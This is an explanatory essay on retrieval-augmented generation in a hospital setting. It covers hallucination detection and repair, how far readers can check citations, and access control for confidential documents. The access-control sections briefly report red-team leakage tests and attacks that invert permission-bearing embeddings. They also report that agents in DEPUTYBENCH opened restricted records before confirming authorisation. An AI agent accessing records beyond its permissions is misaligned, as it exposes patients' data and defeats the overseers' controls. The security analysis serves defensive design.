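*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests a trained detector on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. The detector correctly flagged 740 flawed answers and missed 203. It wrongly flagged 176 sound answers and passed the other 1,581. Its precision was 80.8% in this test, where 35% of the answers were flawed, but would be only 47% if 10% were flawed and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. Some of the 176 false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's original labels, which the test used, had missed. The results come from the best of five training runs, one of which produced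 no usable output.

Using a detector to estimate how many answers are right or wrong requires similar care. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether three models had answered multi-step questions correctly. The models were right 30–33% of the time, but the judge's estimate was 52–57% because it accepted between 32% and 43% of the wrong answers. (One table in the paper gives the true rate as 21%, which does not fit the judge's reported error rates.) The test measured correctness, not faithfulness, but a detector's errors would distort an estimate of faithfulness in the same way.

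### Repairing flagged answers

Once a detector has flagged an answer, a system can warn the reader, withhold the answer or try to correct it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three automatic ways to correct the 916 answers their detector had flagged. A program split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, checked each against the source. The system then deleted the claims that failed, replaced them with source text, or had a smaller model rewrite them. If a rewrite failed a second check, the system tried source text, and if that also failed, it deleted the claim.

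| | Untouched | Deletion | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| Answers the main judge still considered flawed | 94% | 54% | 65% |

Replacement with source text came between the two in the judge's ratings. All three judge models ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of the size of the effect varied widely. One of them, Gemma, rated more than 94% of the answers as flawed whatever the system did. Human annotators had found 176 answers clean, but the judges rated only 2% to 26% of these as clean before any repair. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

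The system also edited 83.5% of those 176 clean answers. Only 40.1% of the claims the checking model rejected overlapped with an error marked by a human, and each wrong rejection led to an unnecessary edit. Some edits made the text worse. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the atmosphere with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The study still counted this as text kept.

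Deletion would remove claims (c), (d) and (e) from the nurse's answer and give it a perfect faithfulness score, because the remaining claims, the 24-hour rule and the date of the notice, are fully supported. But it would also remove the only sentence that addressed her question, without telling her that the documents she can read do not answer it. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether repaired answers were complete or helpful, and they do not recommend one method over another.

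### Running a detector on confidential files

A judge model run by an outside company receives the question, the answer and the retrieved passages. For an investigator's question about the recall, it would receive P3, which names the injured patient. Replacing the name with a code in both the answer and the passages would help a little, but the judge still needs the dates and events, which may be enough to identify the patient.

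If the hospital already sends its passages to a supplier to generate answers, it can use that supplier's model as the judge without sending them to anyone else. But models tend to score their own output higher.

A hospital can instead run the detector on its own computers. Small checkers like MiniCheck need little hardware, and Mulakkayala and colleagues ran their whole repair system with open-weight models on one or two data-centre graphics processors. Yu and colleagues replaced RT4CHART's usual judge, GPT-4o mini, with the open-weight GLM-4.7. On RAGTruth++, recall rose from 71.8% to 98.3% and precision fell from 84.5% to 80.8%. Precision fell further on their larger set, from 78.1% to 66.3%. A hospital can therefore keep its files in-house and still use a strong judge, though it may get more false alarms.

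Detectors that use internal signals require access to the model's weights, so a hospital can use them if it runs an open-weight model itself, but not if it uses a commercial model over the internet. Repeated sampling works in both cases and involves no additional company, but every extra run sends the same confidential passages to the model again.

Wherever the detector runs, it has to check the answer against the context the answering model received. If it checked against the whole recall file, it would wrongly pass claims (c) and (e) in the nurse's answer.

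Human labels are harder to obtain than computing power. A detector's scores on news articles and web pages may not hold for incident reports, so the hospital has to test it on its own answers. The people who label those answers must be allowed to read the files, so answers based on P3 need investigators to label them. TRIVIA+ needed 18 trained annotators and several votes per answer, which few hospitals could arrange among staff with the right clearance.

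Labels from a judge model are a poor substitute for human labels. Von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 answers labelled by their judge to 200 labelled by people. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points, because the judge made too many errors. A more accurate judge would help more, but the hospital would need human labels to measure the judge's accuracy.

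Measuring a detector's recall also takes more human labels than it might seem. If 10% of answers are flawed, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 flawed ones, and a recall of 72% measured on 20 answers has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Reviewers also need to read unflagged answers, because reading only the flagged ones would show the detector's precision but none of the errors it missed. In the example of 1,000 answers, they would have to read about 32 unflagged answers for every missed error they found.

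## Whether a reader can check the answer

Verifiability is a particular reader's practical ability to check a claim against its source. An investigator can open P3 and confirm that the manufacturer's warning came on 27 February, but the nurse cannot, even though the claim and the passage are the same for both.

To check a claim, a reader needs:

- a pointer precise enough to lead to the evidence;
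- permission to open the source;
- the skill to judge whether the source supports the claim;
- a cost of checking below the cost of finding the answer without the assistant.

A reader given a citation to a 200-page pump manual has the right source but still has to search it. *LAQuer* (2025) defines a stricter task, in which the reader selects a phrase in the answer and the system returns only the source text needed to verify that phrase. For the date in claim (c), the system would return the first half of P3, without the words about the injured patient. Even with the right page open, a reader may lack the expertise to check a claim. The nurse can compare two dates, but she may need an engineer to judge a claim about the pump's software.

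Checking an answer takes longer when it cites more sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 responses to medical questions from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The summaries averaged 283 words, and those with citations cited an average of 8.5 sources. A reader who read eight or nine web pages to confirm one short summary would probably save no time by using it.

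A faithful answer can be hard to check, and an unfaithful one can be easy. These examples are for an investigator whose context contains P1, P2 and P3:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The notice went out on 4 March", citing P2 | "The notice was late", with no citation |
| Unfaithful | "The notice went out on 1 March", citing P2 | "The pump is the most common in Europe", with no citation |

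The wrong date does little harm if the investigator opens P2 and sees the right one. To check that the notice was late, the investigator would have to find the rule and both dates, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

### How often people open the sources

Readers usually don't check a claim even when they can. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview. Many everyday searches also matter little to the person searching, and a nurse dealing with a device recall would probably check more often.

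People click more in experiments that ask them to judge answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The students were still satisfied, mostly rating the systems above 4 out of 5.

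In a larger experiment, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious AI system. Four of the answers came with links, and participants clicked at least one link in 26% of these cases. Most participants (189) never clicked a link, while 45 did so for all four answers.

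The way sources are displayed may have more effect on how much people read them than on how they use them afterwards. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four displays for people writing essays with an AI assistant. People seemed to read more often when they had to expand a source, but the essays cited about 5.4 to 5.5 sources with every display.

### Trust and error detection

Citations raise trust even among readers who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Participants checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and the study counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as checking. They gave lower ratings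 to the answers they checked.

Some participants saw random citations, taken from other people's questions. The paper's abstract states that citations raised trust even then, but its numbers only weakly support this. Citations added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of 0.13. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so small differences look more certain than they are.

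In a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that reference links increased people's trust in Google's AI answers, and that broken or invented links increased it as much as valid ones.

More trust would be harmless if readers also caught more errors. To test whether they did, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues made half of the fictitious system's answers wrong. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

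| What participants saw | Share who were right when the AI was right | Share who were right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources without an explanation helped people reject wrong answers. But a RAG system normally writes an explanation with citations, and people did hardly better with both than with the answer alone. A fluent explanation apparently cancels most of the benefit of the sources.

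Opening the sources helped more. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. They also took about twice as long over each question (2.1 minutes against 1.1, counting right and wrong AI answers together). Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gain may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links generally led to accurate and relevant pages.

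### Highlighting

Highlights make answers faster to check, but whether they help readers catch errors seems to depend on what they mark. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw answers in which the model had highlighted the facts it took from the question. These students took less time per answer than students without highlights (47 seconds against 62) and accepted more of the correct answers, but they caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% against 72.2%).

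In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) highlighted suspect sentences instead. Twelve people read AI answers about an invented company and took short quizzes on what the company's documents said. They could open the documents at any time.

| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
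| Separate colours for contradicted and baseless sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written reason for each | 86.9% |

Adding written reasons to the colours brought no measurable gain, but participants tended to rank the more detailed displays as more useful. They also opened the documents less often when they had the reasons, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12, though the evidence for this drop is weak.

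The two experiments may have had different results because marking the supporting facts reassures readers, while marking doubtful sentences prompts them to check the source. The tasks were too different to be sure. For a hospital, marking doubtful sentences looks safer, provided the detector is accurate. The detector used by Kamei and colleagues labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly, but most of the errors were planted, which made them easier to detect. In a follow-up, the researchers deliberately gave half of the answers wrong labels. Participants got 78.6% of the quiz questions right for those answers and 90.0% for the rest. The two halves contained different answers, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

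### Claims that no citation can verify

Suppose the nurse asks whether the pump harmed anyone. P1, P2 and P4 do not mention harm, so the assistant replies, "No document mentions harm to a patient." This is false because P3 does. A reader cannot verify such a claim from a citation, because a citation points to one piece of text and the claim is about every document in the collection. "None of the retrieved passages mentions harm" would be accurate, but it covers only the few passages the search returned.

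The claim that an answer leaves out nothing important has the same problem, because it implies that no other document matters. Lawyers meet this problem when they have to find the relevant documents in a large collection. In technology-assisted review, a program ranks the documents, people read the most promising ones, and the review stops before anyone has read everything. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe two measures of what such a review has missed:

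recall = (relevant documents found) / (all relevant documents)

elusion = (relevant documents left unread) / (all documents left unread)

Reviewers don't know how many relevant documents remain unread, so they estimate the number from a random sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls sampling the method of choice when a review needs a statistical guarantee, as in some legal cases.

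Suppose the hospital wants to find every document about the pump recall in an archive of 100,000. Staff read the 2,000 documents the search ranked highest and find 400 relevant ones. They then read a random 1,000 of the other 98,000 and find two more.

- Estimated elusion is 2/1,000 = 0.2%.
- The estimated number of missed documents is 0.2% of 98,000 = 196.
- Estimated recall is 400 / (400 + 196) = 67%.

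Of the unread documents, 99.8% are irrelevant, but the search has probably missed a third of the relevant documents. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two documents. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 36% to 94%.

Even a sample with no relevant documents leaves considerable doubt about recall. If a share *q* of the unread documents were relevant, a sample of *n* would contain no relevant documents with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/q. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 rules out an elusion above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. In this archive, that is 294 documents, so recall could still be as low as 58%.

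Random sampling is nearly useless for checking a claim that something is absent from the documents. If exactly one of the 98,000 unread documents mentions harm, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it, and a reader would have to read 95% of the documents to have a 95% chance of finding it. A keyword search for "harm" or "injury" is far more likely to find it, though it would miss a report that used other words. The assistant can make an absence claim partly checkable by listing which files it searched and with which terms, so the reader can repeat the search.

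Reviewers also have to be careful about when they take the sample. A common practice is to set aside some relevant documents as a test set and stop the review once it has found enough of them. Lewis, Yang and Frieder show that this overstates recall, because the review stops the first time the test set reaches the target, which may happen by chance. In their simplified example, every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. If the test set has ten documents and the review stops when it finds the fifth, true recall in a large collection averages only about 45%. A search agent that stopped when it passed such a test would have the same bias. Drawing a fresh sample after the search has ended avoids this bias.

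Recall counts every document equally, even though missing P3 matters more than missing fifty copies of P2. A map of the collection can help readers notice when an answer leaves out a whole topic. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) gave 18 people AI summaries of 60-document collections, with the documents either in a plain list or arranged on a map. The share of people who correctly identified the collection's topics was 72 to 78 percentage points higher with a map than with a list, depending on the map's layout. The maps made no significant difference to how well people spotted unsupported claims.

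### When the reader may not open the source

In a confidential collection, the evidence for an answer may be in a document the reader is not allowed to see. The hospital could have the assistant decline to answer the nurse's question, show her a redacted extract from P3, or ask an investigator to check the answer for her. In each case she can open P1 and P2 herself.

| | What the nurse learns about the recall's timing | What she has to take on trust |
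|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The documents open to her do not settle it | That the search missed nothing she may read |
| Redacted extract | The warning came on 27 February, so the notice was late | That the extract is genuine and the hidden text does not change its meaning |
| Check by an investigator | The notice was late | That the investigator read P3 carefully and judged it correctly |

A refusal reveals the least, but it is itself an absence claim, and the nurse can test it only by searching the files she is allowed to read. (The wording of a refusal can also give away that a restricted document exists, a problem for access control.)

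The redacted extract gives her the words "The manufacturer warned the hospital on 27 February", so she can apply the 24-hour rule herself and see that the notice was due by 28 February. She cannot rule out that a hidden sentence would change her conclusion, for example by recording that the manufacturer withdrew the warning the next day. Someone with access to P3 therefore has to choose the extract, and it should keep the original wording, since a paraphrase would be one more claim to check. The hospital must also be willing to release the date.

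An investigator can check the answer without disclosing any of P3 to the nurse, but the verdict still reveals some information. If the investigator confirms claim (e), the nurse learns that the notice was late. This option therefore suits cases in which she is allowed to know the conclusion but not the evidence. The investigator also has to specify which claim the verdict covers, because confirming the date of the warning does not confirm that the notice was late. The experiments on trust suggest that an investigator who sees the assistant's fluent answer before checking P3 may approve it too readily, so it would be safer to note the date from P3 first.

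Few hospitals could have an investigator check every answer, but one could check a random sample. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the 3/q rule to the decision to skip review. To support an error rate below 1%, the investigator would need to check about 300 answers of the same kind and find no errors. The paper's 140 error-free briefs support only a rate below 2.1%, and even that bound is optimistic because the briefs came from only 20 sets of material. A sample also estimates only the general error rate, so the nurse still wouldn't know whether her own answer is correct.

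If the hospital will release the date, the redacted extract is her best option because she has to take the least on trust. If it will release only the conclusion, she needs the investigator. If it will release neither, the assistant should decline to say whether the notice was late.

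## Access control: what an answer may reveal to whom

File permissions control who may open a document. An assistant can pass on the contents without showing the file, so it also needs a rule about who may learn what the document says. Suppose P3 reaches the model's context when the nurse asks about the recall. She then learns from claim (c) that the manufacturer's warning came on 27 February, which only P3 records. The hospital can hide the citation or block the link, but she still knows the date. Claim (c) cites P2, which she may open, so a program that compared only the citations with her permissions would not detect the problem.

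### Non-interference

Non-interference is the requirement that documents a user may not read make no difference to the answers that user gets. If D is the full collection and Dᵤ is the part that user *u* may read, then for every question *q* and every possible answer *a*:

P(a | q, D) = P(a | q, Dᵤ)

Each answer a user might get must be as probable as it would be if the restricted documents had never been indexed. The definition compares probabilities because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that a model given only P1, P2 and P4 guesses the date 27 February in 1% of runs. If adding P3 to the index raises that rate to 90%, P3 has leaked. If the rate stays at 1%, claim (c) is a lucky guess, which makes the answer unfaithful but reveals nothing about P3. A single answer is not enough to tell the two cases apart, but a tester can do so by building a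 second index without P3 and asking the question many times on each.

Refusals must meet the same standard. If the system replies, "You do not have permission to see the document that answers this," the nurse learns that such a document exists. If she had asked whether the pump harmed anyone, that reply would come close to a yes. The reply "The documents you can read do not settle this" is safe, provided she would have received it even if P3 had never existed.

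The hospital can still release part of a restricted file. If it adds the redacted extract described earlier to the index as a new passage for all staff, the extract belongs to Dᵤ and is therefore compatible with non-interference.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, distinguishes three degrees of protection. The paper is about assistants that remember conversations with different groups of people, but the distinctions also apply to documents:

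- Context exclusion means that the model never receives a forbidden item.
- Slot non-interference means that forbidden items never take up places in the search results, so they cannot push out permitted ones.
- Selection non-interference means that forbidden items do not influence the ranking at all.

Selection non-interference is hard to achieve on a shared index. Keyword search gives rare words more weight, normally measuring rarity across the whole index. If thousands of restricted files mention "pump", the word carries less weight in the nurse's search, and different passages may rank highest. Liu's two reference systems provide context exclusion and slot non-interference. Preventing restricted files from affecting word weights would require separate word counts for each audience.

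### Where a system can enforce permissions

A search program's ranking takes no account of who may read a passage. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that when several companies share a system, one company's question can bring up another's confidential data simply because that data scores highest. A secure search, as *Securing the Agent* defines it, returns only

{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and u may read d }

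where θ is a minimum score. On paper the order of the two conditions makes no difference. In practice it does, because a search keeps only the top few passages.

| Place of enforcement | Does the model read P3 when the nurse asks? | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | No | Duplicate copies, missed documents | A document in the wrong index |
| Filter before search | No | Permission labels on every passage | A wrong or outdated label |
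| Filter after search | No, but other programs may | More passages to fetch and check | Too few passages left |
| Filter on the answer | Yes | A check of every answer | A secret in ordinary words |
| Trained model | Yes | Training for each permission level | An unforeseen prompt |

With separate indexes, the hospital would put P1, P2 and P4 in one index for all staff and all four passages in another for investigators. P3 then can't affect even the ranking of the nurse's results, because the nurse's index doesn't contain it. But overlapping groups require more indexes, and strict separation can hide documents from people who are entitled to them. In Liu's tests, an assistant that searched only the current conversation's store found 74.0% of the evidence its users were allowed to see, while one that searched a shared store with permission checks found 97.2%.

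A system can keep all passages in one index and filter them before the search, so that it considers only passages the user may read. It either labels each passage with the groups allowed to see it or first fetches a list of the documents the user may read. Liu tested this kind of filter on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts assembled with the filter contained a forbidden item, whereas 82% of those assembled without any check did.

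Filtering first also improved the results. When Liu added eight facts about other people to a history, the share of relevant evidence found for one type of question fell from 97.4% to 61.6% in the unfiltered search but stayed at 97.4% in the filtered search. However, the test used a keyword search that examined every permitted item. Searches of large embedding indexes avoid comparing the question with every passage, and filters can make them miss relevant passages.

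Filtering after search is the most common approach, according to OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission checker. The system searches the whole index, checks each result and passes on only the permitted ones. Suppose it fetches the two passages closest to the nurse's question, P3 and P2, and drops P3. An index without P3 would have returned P1 as well as P2, so the nurse misses the 24-hour rule because of a document she may not read. This violates non-interference even though no text has leaked.

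Fetching more passages than the model needs reduces this problem. Liu's version fetched 20, kept five and lost nothing, but no history contained more than eight distracting items. If most of the matching files in an archive are restricted, all 20 passages could be too. Any program that handles the results before the access check, such as one that reorders them, also receives restricted text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites a test by Rohith Namboothiri in which this design exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries.

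A filter on the answer lets the model read everything and then checks the output for secrets. Such filters can recognise a patient number or a marked phrase. But *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) explains that filters cannot determine whether an answer derives from a document this user may not read. Nothing in the date "27 February", for example, shows that it came from P3. Answer filters are more useful when the user may read the source but the system must not reproduce it. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives the example of subscribers whose assistant may search copyrighted books but must not print whole chapters.

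### Training a model to respect roles

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to control what a model does with restricted text already in its context. It trains a small addition to the model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

They first ran the same question and documents with and without an instruction stating the user's permissions, and compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between reading and writing. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. The trained addition shifts the hidden state along such directions while the model writes:

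h′ = h + α Rᵀ( W R h + b − R h )

Here *h* is the original hidden state, and *R* extracts the part of it that varies with permissions. *W* and *b* are numbers learned for one permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. An α of about 0.5 worked best, because weaker changes leaked restricted information and stronger ones also suppressed permitted information.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on about 16,000 hospital administration documents, with four user roles and four permission levels for each. Leakage is the share of answers that revealed information beyond the user's permission level, and F1 measures how well the answers conveyed the permitted facts.

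| | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leakage | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 85.3% | 97.0% | 77.3% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% |
| Adjusted hidden states | 0.0% | 82.8% | 2.5% | 80.4% |

Both models are small and well behind the current best models, which would probably follow written rules more reliably. A leakage rate of 2.5% would still mean 25 leaks in every 1,000 answers like those in the test. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using the method in addition to ordinary access control. The method suits records that a user may read only in part, where removing the whole passage would withhold too much. A hospital could instead split such records into separate passages before indexing them, and then an ordinary permission filter would be enough.

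A model that has learned from confidential documents needs a stricter rule, because no filter can remove a passage from its weights. Bhatt and colleagues would give such a model only to people who may read all of the organisation's documents it was trained on. A model trained on P1, P2 and P4 could serve all staff, but adding P3 would restrict it to investigators. The organisation must therefore choose between training on more documents and serving more people. Microsoft applies this access rule in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies train models on their own files.

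### Permissions built into the embeddings

Some researchers have tried to separate the groups through the search itself, so that the database needs no permission labels. Documents with the same access rules form a policy, and each policy gets its own secret transformation. A trusted server applies that transformation to the embeddings of those documents and to the questions of users covered by the policy.

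One version attaches an anchor to each embedding. An anchor is an extra list of numbers, which has length 1 and is at right angles to the anchors of all other policies. The server multiplies it by a number M before attaching it. When a question and a passage belong to the same policy, their anchors add M² to the similarity score. When they belong to different policies, the anchors add nothing. The original similarity lies between −1 and 1, so

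- a passage under the same policy scores at least M² − 1;
- a passage under another policy scores at most 1.

If M² is greater than 2, every permitted passage therefore ranks above every forbidden one, whatever their content. (Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 divides all the scores by the same number, so the order stays the same.) But the system can still return forbidden passages. If the nurse's policy covers only P1, P2 and P4 and the system returns four passages, the fourth will be P3 unless the system also sets a minimum score.

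In a November 2026 analysis, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*) tested published methods of this kind on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Without access control, the search returned at least one unauthorised passage for every question, and about 86% of all returned passages were unauthorised. With the transformations, it returned no unauthorised passages and found as many relevant ones as it would have with an ideal filter applied beforehand.

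The transformations protected the stored embeddings much less well. An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo a transformation well enough to reproduce 80% of the normal search results. The attacker needed between 200 and 1,800 pairs to forge a question that the database accepted under someone else's policy. Nouyep and colleagues assume that the attacker gets these pairs by colluding with the company that runs the database, which gives the attacker more access than most would have.

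The database company needed no pairs to sort the stored passages almost perfectly by policy. In the hospital's case, the company could notice that a group of passages with the same restriction was growing and suspect an investigation. It might learn more from ordinary embeddings, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns can be turned back into most of the text they were made from.

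### Roles, attributes and two prototypes

Every method so far relies on rules about who may read what. Role-based rules attach permissions to a job, for example by letting anyone with the role "investigator" read P3. Attribute-based rules grant access based on properties of the user, the document and the situation. Such a rule might let investigators read P3 only if they are assigned to this recall and the case is still open.

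Roles are easy to list and review, but they multiply when access depends on several things at once. *TrustChain-RAG* (Dzialo, 2026) describes a pharmacology researcher who may read restricted files, but only in pharmacology and only in English and French. A purely role-based system needs a separate role for each combination, and Dzialo expects the number to become unmanageable beyond about 50 combinations of subject and language. Attribute-based rules avoid this, but someone has to keep every attribute correct. For example, investigators on a recall case keep their access if nobody marks the case as closed.

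*Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (Chen and Taipalus, 2026) describes a prototype from Tampere University that applies role-based rules before the search. The prototype uses 16,412 medical questions and answers, each labelled with a type such as "treatment" or "prevention". GPT-3.5 classifies the user's question, and a database lists the types each role may access. The system then searches only the permitted types.

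In a test with 500 questions, the share of relevant material in the context rose from 0.89 to 0.95, and answer correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.56. Both gains probably come from matching the type of question rather than from the permissions.

Chen and Taipalus demonstrate the access control with examples but report no leakage rate. Not all of the examples fit their stated policy. In one, a patient receives an answer about the symptoms of leukaemia, although the paper lists symptoms among the types added for doctors. In another, GPT-3.5 classifies a question about research as one about a patient's outlook. Such a misclassification can make an answer worse, but it cannot give a user access to a forbidden type, because the filter takes the permitted types from the database.

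Dzialo's system, presented at the ICCS 2026 conference, links passages, names and concepts in a network across six languages and checks the user's permissions at every step of the search. It leaked restricted content in 2 of 150 attempts to obtain it (1.3%), compared with 9 of 150 (6.0%) for a system that filtered by metadata before searching. If both systems were equally likely to leak, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in sixteen.

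Outside testers found both leaks in 50 attempts, a rate of 4%, while the 100 attempts written internally found none. In each case, a name appeared in two subject areas with different restrictions, and a programming error gave the combined entry the looser restriction. Dzialo had proved mathematically that the search returns only permitted entries, but the proof applies to the design, not the code. A hospital that tests only with its own questions could likewise miss such leaks.

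### Copies, caches and summaries

A filter that works from a copy of the permissions can be out of date. If the hospital restricts a file on Monday morning but the index doesn't update its labels until that night, the assistant can keep quoting the file all day. The update also has to reach every passage taken from the file. When only a person's role changes, labels that name groups are easier to maintain than labels that name people, because the hospital can edit the group without relabeling the passages.

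Stored permission labels can become outdated. Checking the live permission system avoids this but takes time for each document. A system can filter on the stored labels first and then check only the few remaining passages live. Liu's design filters before ranking and checks permissions again before every call to the model, so a withdrawn permission takes effect from the next call.

Caches can bypass these checks. To save time and money, a system may store its answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question. For example, an investigator asks whether the recall was on time and receives an answer that includes the date from P3. If the nurse then asks the same question and gets the stored answer, no search takes place, so no filter runs. The system should reuse an answer only for users with the same permissions, although it will then reuse fewer answers.

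Summaries cause a similar problem when they combine documents with different readers. Liu gives an indivisible summary only to people who may read all of its sources:

readers(summary) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

Under this rule, a weekly safety report based on P2 and P3 goes to investigators only. The programming error in Dzialo's system applied the looser restriction instead. The rule can leave almost no one allowed to read a summary of many files, so writing one version for each audience is often better. Deleting every mixed summary would be simpler but wasteful. In eight matched cases in Liu's study, the rule kept every summary or other derived item available to someone, while deletion kept none.

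### Agents and shared conversations

A search agent opens files through an account. If it uses the nurse's account, the ordinary file permissions apply. Some agents run under a service account, which belongs to the program and can read everything that any of its users might need. The agent may then fetch P3 to answer the nurse's question, using its own rights rather than the nurse's, a problem that Arceo and Narsing call tool-mediated disclosure. They recommend checking permissions on the server, because users can tamper with software on their own devices and skip the check.

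Leaving the decision to the agent is risky. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents working with company records opened restricted ones before confirming that they were authorised. A checklist raised every model's success on these tasks to between 97.2% and 100%, so the models could apply the rule when reminded. But if an agent reads P3 by mistake, P3 is already in its context. A server that checks the nurse's own permissions would not have returned it.

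Answers can also reach people who did not ask the question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes agents that answer in group channels, where the system checks permissions when it retrieves a document but not when it posts the answer. If an investigator asks about the recall in a channel that the nurse also reads, she sees the reply. The conversation history is also a risk, because P3 may still be in the context when she asks the next question.

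Bhatt and colleagues would therefore allow only content that everyone in the interaction may read. In the definition of non-interference, Dᵤ becomes the set of documents that all participants may open. Under the same rule, an assistant drafting Alice's email reply to Bob could use only documents that both may open, unless Alice explicitly agreed to share more. This makes the assistant less helpful in large groups, where people may have few documents in common.

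### When correct enforcement still exposes secrets

Non-interference protects only documents outside Dᵤ. If someone had saved P3 on a site open to all staff, the assistant could tell the nurse the injured patient's name without breaking any rule. This is oversharing, where documents are open to more people than their owners intended.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws only on content its user may already open, is the best-known case. In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reports that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in introducing Copilot and publishes a plan for cleaning up permissions. The TikTok is a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help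 with her goals and it tells her, from a file marked "Don't Share", that she is about to lose her job.

A different safeguard failed in February 2026, when Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block this. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error did not by itself show anyone another user's emails. The policies restrict what the assistant may process, even for a user who is allowed to read it. If a hospital relied on such a label to keep P3 out of the assistant, the policy would have to stop the assistant from processing P3 for investigators as well as for the nurse.

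Documents that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose all staff can read three more files: an equipment log showing that the recalled pump was at bed 12 on 2 March, a bed plan showing who was in bed 12, and monthly statistics recording one pump injury that day. Together, these files identify the patient whom P3 names. A filter that checks each passage separately cannot prevent this, because the nurse may read all three. Executive Order 13526, the US order on state secrets, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something secret. A hospital could restrict the bed plan or remove exact dates from the statistics, but someone would first have to notice that the files identify the patient when combined.

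### Whether the assistant creates the risk

Simon Azzopardi, head of the software company CoreView, blames old permissions: "The risk was always there but AI has made it visible and urgent." On this view, the nurse could always have opened a misfiled P3, and the assistant has only revealed the mistake. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, argues in John's article that permission systems relied on effort to deter curious people. Finding a misplaced file used to take a person hours, but an AI agent can keep searching without getting tired.

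An invented calculation shows why the effort matters. Suppose 1,000 employees can open a misfiled document, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If an assistant raises each person's chance of finding the file to 1 in 100, someone will almost certainly find it, even though nobody has changed a permission. People may also find the file without looking for it, as the employee in the sketch does. Ordinary company search engines had already made files easier to find, so the assistant adds to an existing risk, but it can add a lot.

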